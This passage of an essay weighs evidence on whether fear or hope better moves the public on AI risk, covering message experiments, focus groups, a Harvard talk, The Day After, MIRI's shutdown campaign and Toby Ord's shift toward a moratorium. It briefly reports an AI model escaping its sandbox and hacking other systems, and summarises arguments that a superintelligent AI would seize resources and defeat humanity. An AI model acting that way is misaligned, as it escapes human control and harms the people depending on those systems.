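With this method, choosing the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible pairs. Someone who picks the job message as best and the extinction message as worst has ranked the job message above the other three, and the extinction message below the two in the middle. People also can't give every message the same high mark, as they can when they rate messages one at a time.

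But the scores show only how the messages compare with each other. They always add up to zero, so some messages will usually score below zero even if all of them are persuasive. People might make the same choices whether the four messages would get 24, 23, 22 and 21 people in every hundred to sign a petition or only 4, 3, 2 and 1. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a real petition and a comparison group that saw no message. People may also be wrong about what would get them to act.

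In the actual test, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. For jobs and children, messages that stated the risk did better than messages that told a story or said that many other people agreed.

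Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These messages were also about a catastrophe, so people may have disliked the existential risk messages because the wording was vague, not because the danger was so large.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three explanations for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, as terror management theory claims; they underestimate exponential growth; and they struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

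They also wanted campaigners to use worries about jobs and children to win measures, such as independent audits, that would reduce catastrophic risks as well. Their interest in the result doesn't make the scores wrong, but they also chose the messages, and each theme's score depended on only three of them. Without one very unpopular message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about zero instead of below zero. The extinction theme might also have scored higher with better messages.

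All six themes were harms, so the test does not show how people would have ranked a hopeful message, such as one about what humanity could achieve by making AI safe.

### A trial with a real petition

In the funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned message experiments in Britain and the United States, with eight groups in each country. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisation ran a preregistered trial on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act.

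Messages about environmental harms scored highest on the trial's index, with 100 points. Those about jobs scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores are not the percentages of readers who were willing to act.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a promise to sign. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

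Messages about extinction did worse than messages about more familiar harms in both the British and American tests, which makes that result more convincing than either test alone. The results on jobs differed, perhaps because of the differences in country and method. People may also worry about their jobs without seeing what politics can do about it. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

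*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concludes that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. When a data centre is proposed, for example, residents know where it would go and which council will decide, and they may have heard of another town that stopped one. They may be willing to act as much because they believe they can stop it as because of the type of harm. An experiment could test this by pairing a warning about extinction with an equally clear action, such as supporting a particular bill before a particular vote.

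### A warning with a real example

People may take a warning about catastrophe more seriously once something has gone wrong. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

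In the first round, the script's reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details emerged of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", or closed test environment, and hacked others. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story in the second script. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that first-round participants had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible.

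The firm reports a sizeable persuasive effect, but it did not run a randomised trial. Between rounds, the firm also changed other parts of the script. It added a line admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed to the effect. Still, the result suggests that a campaign may be able to address both a distant catastrophe and a present harm, because a real incident can make the catastrophe easier to believe.

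In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A more frightening script would not have answered her question, which is about response efficacy.

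Engagious also tested a script that argued against AI safety rules and promised rapid gains in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims, nor did they see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children. They may have been sceptical partly because the script opposed safety rules. But their reaction supports Ord's suspicion that readers will reject a future that sounds too good, and his decision to describe less than he thinks possible.

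### A talk about doom at Harvard

Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 was much closer to pure doom messaging. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, and he was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered objections and questions for most of an hour.

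*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. People who knew little about the subject changed their answers the most.

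| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the effect because people chose from broad ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could move only in large steps. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. People also became more confident in their estimates. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

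Newcomers did not respond to the talk with denial, though a simple reading of Witte's model might suggest they would. But they had all chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and anyone who found the subject absurd or unbearable could stay at home. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. At Harvard, people who knew little began with much the same estimates as everyone else, perhaps because those who were unfamiliar with the subject and unworried did not come.

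The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the talk from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Kestin and Soares, who acknowledge this pressure, were themselves the moderator and the speaker. They did not measure whether anyone later donated, wrote to a politician or changed their mind again.

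It is also unclear whether people left better informed. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% in answer to a similar question, though it did not tell them to assume unimpeded development. If that estimate is right, the talk moved most of those who changed their answers further from the truth, but if Soares is right, it moved them closer while still leaving them far from it.

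### Testing Ord's story

No study found so far has tested Ord's full three-stage story. Johanna's hope article came closest to the first stage, existential security, because it was about reducing the danger. The articles about AI's benefits described a better life but not a dangerous period that people would have to get through first. None of these experiments included anything like the long reflection.

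Researchers could test the parts of the story separately. Four groups would read the same account of the risk from AI. The first would read nothing else, the second would also read about a safety law and how to support it, the third would also read about the long future humanity could have if it avoided the danger, and the fourth would read about both the law and the future.

Everyone would then receive ten dollars and decide how much to give to an organisation working on AI safety. If reading about the future increased donations only among people who had also read about the law, that would suggest Ord's vision needs to be paired with a practical remedy. Another group could read about the long reflection, to see whether people find centuries of careful thought inspiring or dull.

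Such an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups, or about five times as many as Johanna had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of d = 0.1. Researchers would also need several versions of each text, and they should contact people again a month later to see whether any effect had lasted.

The table lists the main studies on AI messages so far. For studies that tested only one message, the last column gives the change that message produced.

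| Study | Design | Outcome | Winner or main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | Randomised: fear, hope, mixed or control; 1,200 Americans | Perceived risk; support for a pause and for regulation | Fear for risk and a pause; no clear winner for regulation |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Randomised: one sentence on promise or danger, with pictures | Support for developing AI | Little difference |
| Science Communication experiment, 2025 | Randomised: article on benefits, article on risks or control; about 3,000 Americans | Expectations of AI; support for regulation | Risks article for regulation |
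| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments with headlines; 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Views of catastrophic and present risks | Catastrophe headlines for concern about catastrophe; no consistent distraction |
| Hou and colleagues | Before and after a "Doomsday" packet; 97 Americans | Opinions about AI | Worse view of AI's impact; less confidence in testing |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Best-worst choice among 18 messages about harms; 1,063 Americans | Which message people thought would make them act | Jobs, then children; existential risk last |
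| Social Change Lab | Randomised: texts on different harms; 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act | Environmental harms; extinction last |
| Engagious | Focus groups with dials; conservatives and liberals | Reactions to scripts | Real incident ahead of executives' warnings |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk; 89 people at Harvard | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Average estimate up six points |

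## Fear and hope in public campaigns on nuclear war and AI

Unlike a ten-minute experiment, a campaign can run for years and reaches people who are free to look away. But nobody assigns a campaign's tone at random, so the effect of fear or hope is hard to separate from that of other differences. *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, as countries were closing their borders because of COVID-19. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the much gloomier book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025, when AI was in the news every day. The books also cover different topics and call for different actions. If one had turned far more readers into campaigners, any of these differences could be the reason.

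Audiences choose what to read and watch. Suppose 30% of the people who read a frightening book later write to a politician, compared with 3% of everyone else. The book may have prompted them to write, or they may have been more likely to write anyway. Speakers also tend to sound more alarmed when the news is alarming, so frightening messages and public concern can increase together without either causing the other.

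### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). The film was controversial before it aired. The National Education Association issued its first "parent advisory", urging parents not to let children watch unattended, according to Powell's master's thesis on the film. ABC followed the film with a live discussion. The guests included Carl Sagan and George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Day After*.

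Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war and were less keen to survive one. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one, and their feelings about nuclear war had become more passive. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

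This result fits poorly with Witte's model, in which people who feel threatened and helpless try to control their fear instead of the danger. Steyaert (1985) had predicted much the same of the film, reasoning that it would frighten viewers without giving them a clear way to remove the threat. But the households Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed lost confidence and still intended to do more. Some may have felt a duty to try, like the people at the New York climate march who had no hope of success. The households may also never have done what they said they would.

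Many of the changes appeared among people who had not watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity around it had contributed to its impact. This makes the film's effect hard to measure by comparing viewers with non-viewers. If, for example, the share of people planning to join a protest rose by ten percentage points among viewers and six among non-viewers, the difference would be only four points, but the whole rise among non-viewers might be due to the weeks of argument that the film provoked.

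A second study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), found much less effect. The team telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it, and looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They concluded that the film had neither transformed opinions on weapons nor mobilised a new antinuclear movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan, whose policies many of the film's supporters opposed. Shultz's appearance straight after the film may have helped Reagan.

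The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Crossen and colleagues took their first measurement after weeks of publicity, so they would have missed any change the publicity had already caused. They also focused on policy and on action that evening, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings and intentions. People can become more worried about nuclear war without changing their views on missiles.

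*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation, found no effect from seeing the film. However, people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it. A researcher who surveyed people only after the broadcast could therefore have concluded that the film made viewers feel more in control.

The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts the film among the events of that autumn that led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". But the same autumn, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders, so historians cannot easily say how much the film contributed.

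The diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, also shows that fear can lead people to support different policies. Reagan wrote that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. An opponent of nuclear weapons would have shared the second aim but not the first. Krepon, in *The Use and Misuse of Nuclear Fear*, observes that people are regularly terrified both by arms controllers, who want fewer weapons, and by deterrence strategists, who do not.

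### The argument that fear had numbed people

In *Scared stiff*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1986, Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti told peace campaigners to stop frightening the public. The article opens with Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician who toured America describing what a small nuclear warhead would do to the place where she was speaking. These speeches, which campaigners called "bombing runs", had brought thousands of people into the movement, but one evening somebody interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

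Sandman and Valenti thought most Americans had gone from fearing nuclear war to being numb to it. Polls suggested that people knew the danger was grave, yet most adults admitted to little fear and did nothing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, called this "psychic numbing". On this account, people use up their energy trying not to feel, and they try even harder when they read another description of burned bodies.

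They admitted that most of the research contradicted their view, since two recent reviews had found that more frightening messages were more persuasive. But they said those experiments used audiences who were barely worried to begin with. A gruesome talk may get someone who never thinks about house fires to buy a smoke alarm, but a person in a burning house doesn't need to hear how horrible fire is.

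This is a good reason not to apply a study of toothbrushing directly to nuclear war, but it isn't evidence that fear does harm. The two authors called their own conclusion a "wager". Numb people are also hard to tell from indifferent ones, because both will say in a survey that they are not very frightened, and neither will join a march. An experiment could help by reassuring some people before telling them how to take part. If numbness is the problem, reassurance should make more of them join.

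Sandman and Valenti recommended four remedies: anger, love, hope and action. Hope included confidence in a solution and a picture of the world people were working for. They pointed to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which attracted millions of new supporters in 1982 because it offered something that seemed achievable. By 1985 many of those supporters no longer believed in the freeze, and some had stopped campaigning. A hopeful campaign may therefore lose supporters when they stop believing in the solution it offers.

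A 1983 study by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely and worried about it more, but were also more likely to think people could prevent it. Marlon and colleagues later found a similar mixture of hope and doubt among Americans willing to take political action on the climate.

They suggested asking people to start with a very small action. Petitioners had noticed that passers-by were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before, perhaps because they then wanted a reason for having signed. If this is right, a campaigner would do better to offer the petition first and explain it afterward.

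The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article comes closest to Ord where Sandman and Valenti write that the peace movement had described the apocalypse very well but had barely begun to describe a plausible world without nuclear weapons. Ord offers a much larger version of the vision they thought was missing. But they also wanted tasks that ordinary supporters could manage, and Ord offers fewer of those.

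Their argument also applies less well to AI. By 1986 Americans had lived with the bomb for four decades. Most people have had only a few years to think about extinction from AI, if they have thought about it at all, so there is less reason to assume they are numb to it.

### A campaign to shut AI down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of which Soares is president, spent most of its history on technical research into controlling AI. It turned to alarming the public after deciding that this research was unlikely to succeed in time. Harlan Stewart, a MIRI staff member, explained in a newsletter that the institute had become more pessimistic about the research but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt AI development for a very long time.

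In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aims to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It expects ordinary lawmaking to produce a weak compromise, and thinks politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would otherwise kill everyone, "including their children". In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to.

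MIRI gives three reasons for being blunt:

- Other organisations already bargain and build coalitions. Many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, it says, but water down the message in public.
- Audiences are tired of political spin and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
- The measures it wants are so drastic that nothing less than the full message will persuade anyone to take them.

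The first reason is partly about what others leave unsaid, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check. Researchers could test the second, a claim about audiences, for example by giving people blunt and diplomatic versions of the same argument and asking which speaker they trust. MIRI cites no such test and, like Ord, chose its tone by judgement. It admits that the effects of its interviews and articles are hard to measure and that it is probably making some mistakes, and it asks supporters to report what happens when people come across its material.

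MIRI's strategy also appeals to humanity's potential, but it does so in a footnote, whereas Ord does so in his opening paragraph. MIRI writes that never building AI smarter than humans "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". It wants people to build such systems once they know how to do it safely.

Some people who disagree with MIRI respect it for being blunt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, congratulated MIRI on stating its position so clearly and said he would try to write something equally blunt.

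### The hope in a book about everyone dying

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the "short, powerful book for general audiences" included in that plan. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot choose what goals those systems end up with. They argue that a superintelligent AI would therefore have its own goals, would need resources that humans depend on, and would win any conflict over them. They are much less certain about when this might happen. Soares said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that it could be that year or in ten years, and that it was easier to predict that it would happen eventually.

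*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a title that begins with "if" because its authors think people can still choose not to build superhuman AI. Penguin, one of the book's publishers, advertises it with the line "it's not too late to change course". According to a review in India's World, the book argues that humanity has done difficult things before when its survival was clearly at stake.

Scott Alexander describes Yudkowsky and Soares's plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Leading countries would sign a treaty banning further progress in AI. Anyone with many of the chips used to train AI would have to admit inspectors, and private individuals might need a licence to own ten or more. The treaty would also ban research that makes training cheaper. If a country that refused to sign built a dangerous data centre, the signatories would bomb the data centre, even if that country threatened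 nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades and suggest that people might use the time to make some humans intelligent enough to solve the problem.

Alexander accepted that this response would be reasonable if the authors were right about the danger. He had little doubt that the major powers could enforce a ban once they agreed on one, but he wanted to know how anyone could get them to agree. Officials can say that they are open to a treaty, and everyone else can talk to friends, protest and vote. Chivers had the same complaint about Ord. The two books differ greatly in mood, but both are weakest at explaining how the reader's efforts would lead to the remedy.

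### How readers took it

The book reached the New York Times best-seller list, but reviewers split sharply over its argument, its style or both. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, while the Guardian's reviewer thought anyone who cared about the future should read it. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that things were worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

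Some reviewers found the warning more believable than the proposed remedies. Steven Levy of Wired thought the proposals for preventing the disaster were even less likely than the disaster. A Times reviewer quoted in Penguin's publicity thought the authors made a credible case that they were not mad, but hoped they were, "because I can't see a way we get off that ladder". That reader had a strong sense of threat and no confidence in a response, the combination Witte warns about. By contrast, a reviewer in The Spectator concluded that humanity could still decide its own fate if enough people recognized the danger.

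Reviewers' reactions show that a frightening argument can leave one person feeling helpless and another determined. But reviewers are unusual readers, and they have to finish the book, so their reactions don't show how many ordinary readers respond in each way. Sales figures don't show this either, since a person may buy a book with an alarming title, agree with it and do nothing.

### The two books side by side

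The table compares what Ord wrote about AI and humanity's future in 2020 with what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025.

| | *The Precipice* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About one in ten that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century | Near certainty of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods |
| Cause | Humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom | Nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend |
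| Remedy | Research on safe AI, better institutions and more caution | A worldwide ban, enforced by military strikes if necessary |
| Role of the reader | Work on the problem, donate or start conversations | Spread the warning, protest, vote and press for a treaty |
| Ending | Centuries of reflection, then a vast future | People can still stop, and would then have decades to find a safe way forward |

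The probabilities measure different things. Ord estimated the overall chance of disaster, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what follows if somebody does. A person who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving this century, and thinks it would then have a 20% chance of ruining humanity's future, puts the overall risk at 10%, the same as Ord. Someone who accepts the 50% but thinks ruin would be 97% likely puts it at about 49%.

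In 2023 Ord told 80,000 Hours that his one-in-ten figure was for existential catastrophe, not extinction. An AI that took control might keep some people alive to study them or to have them look after its computers, and Ord would still count that as an existential catastrophe.

The remedies people favour depend on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Those who think it would almost certainly kill everyone have an obvious reason to ask for a ban, since they consider more safety research and better institutions hopelessly inadequate. But a ban could also delay cures for many diseases, which matters more to people who think superintelligence would probably go well. So if MIRI wins fewer supporters than a gentler organisation, the reason may be its tone, or it may be that people don't want a ban.

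### How Ord changed his mind about slowing down

In 2020 Ord recommended against trying to slow technological progress, partly because other countries could get ahead of any that held back. He also thought that if the few people thinking seriously about humanity's long-term future argued against progress, they would "probably just annoy and alienate" the people they wanted to persuade. He preferred to make humanity wiser, for example through institutions that help countries act in their common interest.

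Ord was less sure by June 2023. Within a few weeks, the heads of three leading AI companies and many scientists had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, had published a similar warning. Ord told 80,000 Hours that "going slow together" had become more realistic, if the main countries could check on one another. Two years later, in Forethought's podcast episode *Inference Scaling, AI Agents, and Moratoria*, he discussed what earlier scientific moratoria might teach people about AI.

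Ord now wants a moratorium on superintelligence, and he explained why to Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because work resumes automatically after a pause, whereas people would have to decide to lift a moratorium. He hasn't settled where the limit should be. Governments could cap what AI systems can do, limit how much more capable they become each year, or restrict the computing power that companies use to automate AI research.

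He gave a moral reason as well as a practical one. If less than half of humanity wants superintelligence, he said, it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building it. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. This is an expected-value argument, but unlike the ones he had called nerdy, it doesn't depend on a tiny probability or on 10<sup>30</sup> future people.

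Ord also thinks a moratorium could provoke a backlash, and that companies could stockpile computer chips while they waited, ready to race as soon as it ended. But a ban that lasted for years might come to seem normal, and investors might lose interest.

He still sounds hopeful. He told Wiblin that scientists could have tried to clone humans but mostly decided they did not want to, which he credits more to changed morals than to inspectors. He also said that America and the Soviet Union proved they were destroying bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks it took people a long time to come up with that idea, and he is impatient with those who think about how to check an AI treaty for less than a day and conclude, "It's probably impossible, and so I guess we will all die."

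Part of Ord's hope depends on leaders becoming afraid. He expects America and China to become more willing to make a deal once powerful AI systems exist and leaders can see the danger to their own families. This is plausible only if progress is gradual. Ord warns that AI could speed up AI research so much that society would not first experience the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation. In that case, leaders might not be frightened until it was too late to make a deal.

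In six years Ord has moved much closer to MIRI's demand without adopting its tone. He still disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely disaster is and how quickly it could come. His example shows that a speaker can ask for drastic action and also say there are good reasons to think it will work.

### Hopeful messages about AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI, published the best-known hopeful essay about the technology, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and he described what it might do for mental health, poverty, democracy and work. He had mostly talked about the risks until then, he wrote, partly because AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. But he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they also needed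 something to fight for.

Amodei's later essays are darker. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he warned that developers do not understand how their own systems work and may run out of time to find out. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote at length about AI systems that turn against people, engineered diseases, dictatorship and mass unemployment. That essay's title comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a character wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei thinks that humanity can get through this period if it acts decisively, and that stopping AI or substantially slowing it is unrealistic.

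That position is very close to the one in *The Precipice*. Both draw on Sagan, compare humanity to a teenager and express doubts about holding technology back. Ord has since dropped those doubts, but Amodei runs a company that depends on their being right.

Non-profits also run hopeful projects. The Foresight Institute, which promotes beneficial technology, has a programme called Existential Hope that offers a podcast and courses in which people work out detailed pictures of good futures. Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined the programme's name in their 2015 paper to mean the chance of a sudden great gain, but the programme uses it to mean something closer to an attitude that people can learn.

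*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary released in American cinemas in March 2026, mixes fear and hope. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, interviewed people who expect AI to destroy humanity, people who expect it to bring abundance, and the heads of several AI companies. He calls himself an "apocaloptimist" because he ends up taking both possibilities seriously. Johanna's mixed article also went from fear to hope, but it did not clearly win more support for regulation than the others, so there is little reason to assume that this combination is the most persuasive.

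A hopeful message about AI can also call for slowing its development. Daniel Kokotajlo's team became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that includes an ending in which AI kills everyone. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed him about its successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what he wants to happen, including an agreement between America and China to slow AI development.

### Whether hope serves the companies

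A company that expects its product to cure cancer has an obvious reason to say so. The experiment in Science Communication also gives critics some support, since Americans who read about AI's benefits became more supportive of developing it. A reader of Amodei's first essay might reasonably conclude that every year of delay means more deaths. If so, a hopeful message could weaken support for the caution its author recommends.

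But when AI company leaders warned of extinction in 2023, many people called that advertising too, reasoning that a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this puzzled him, because executives do not usually say that their product might kill your family and that someone should regulate them. He pointed out that scientists and former heads of state had given the same warning. He said he would have been delighted if oil and tobacco companies had been as frank when the first evidence against their products appeared.

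If both hope and fear can serve a company, we can learn little about its motives from its tone. We learn more by asking what the speaker wants people to do and who would pay for it. A moratorium would cost an AI company most of its future income, while a call to develop AI carefully might cost it very little. Someone who benefits from a policy can still be right about it, but listeners should want more evidence from Amodei for the claim that nobody can stop AI than from someone who would lose money if it were true.

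Non-profits have interests too. Alexander once asked MIRI why he should give it money when rival groups had more Harvard graduates and more famous supporters. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". An organisation that stands out for its bluntness could find it awkward to become less certain. According to Astral Codex Ten, both the blunt and the moderate camps sincerely believe what they say and also think it makes better publicity. Ord has a connection to disclose as well, since by 2023 he had been visiting the AI company DeepMind for most of a decade.

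### Honesty about hope and doom

MIRI says it is telling the truth as it sees it, which would be a good reason for its tone even if the tone put people off. Alexander guesses that its leaders put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 95% to 99%. If someone who believed that gave a talk with nine minutes on the diseases AI might cure and one minute on the danger, each sentence might be true, but the audience would leave thinking the good outcome was likely. If MIRI is right that many people in other organisations privately share its view, some of their reassuring public statements may be misleading in the same way.

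The argument also works in reverse. Someone who thinks disaster has a one-in-ten chance can't honestly adopt MIRI's slogan, because they think people would probably survive. Even if they thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of ruining humanity's future, the slogan would have an 80% chance of being false. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Book Review*, agreed with nearly all of the central claim but wanted to add "probably" before "dies", which would spoil the title's rhythm but make it match what the reviewer believes.

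Speakers can be honest about the odds without sounding calm, and those who put the risk at one in ten can still be very frightening. An engineer who thinks a block of flats has a 10% chance of collapsing tonight should tell the residents to leave without claiming that it will definitely collapse. Ord can likewise call a one-in-ten chance of losing humanity's whole future appalling.

An honest speaker can still be wrong. Another review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, holds that the only question that matters about a claim like this is whether it is correct. A sincere speaker with a bad estimate will misinform an audience as thoroughly as a cynical one, so readers need reasons to accept both MIRI's figure and Ord's.

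Speakers also have to consider people who never read past the title. Alexander mentions the view that a book mainly serves to generate a burst of publicity that fixes "a paragraph or so of text" in the public's mind. On that view, most people who hear of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will learn its conclusion but not its evidence or its authors' uncertainty about timing. Ord similarly told 80,000 Hours that people can judge a speaker's sincerity in a conversation, but when they read a 280-character post on social media, they may just think, "Well, you would say that, wouldn't you?"

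### Public opinion and politics up to late 2026

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023 and then stayed worried. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern was generally lower in a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, where a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

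The jump in concern came between Pew's surveys in December 2022 and August 2023. In those months, people started using ChatGPT in large numbers, more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and company leaders signed the statement on extinction. Any of these could have increased concern. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reported a significant rise in public awareness of AI's dangers, but his own book had already been out for three years when concern jumped. The book had reached an influential audience, since the UN secretary-general's plan for his second term drew on it extensively, but that is different from worrying the public.

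The steady figures after 2023 don't show that MIRI's campaign failed. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so a parent worried about homework and a person worried about extinction could give the same answer. MIRI's book also came out after the 2025 survey.

People can be concerned about AI without thinking about it often. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on from extinction and was using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Campaigners were still pressing the issue, and a few months earlier a coalition that included Nobel laureates, faith leaders and prominent AI scientists had demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. In the opinion piece *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*,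 Hunt, a British peer, urged the UK to take up the cause.

AI then became a prominent issue in the American elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. But someone who has never heard of superintelligence may vote for tighter rules on AI because they worry about their job, their electricity bill or their child's chatbot.

The results don't show that either fear or hope works better. When one party wins an election easily, a campaign group looks successful if it backed more of that party's candidates, whatever it said about AI. Events can also change the argument, as the Hugging Face incident seemed to do in Engagious' focus groups.

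Safety campaigners deserve some credit for having proposals ready when politicians became interested. The polls and election results don't show whether frightening messages, hopeful messages or higher electricity bills contributed most to that interest.
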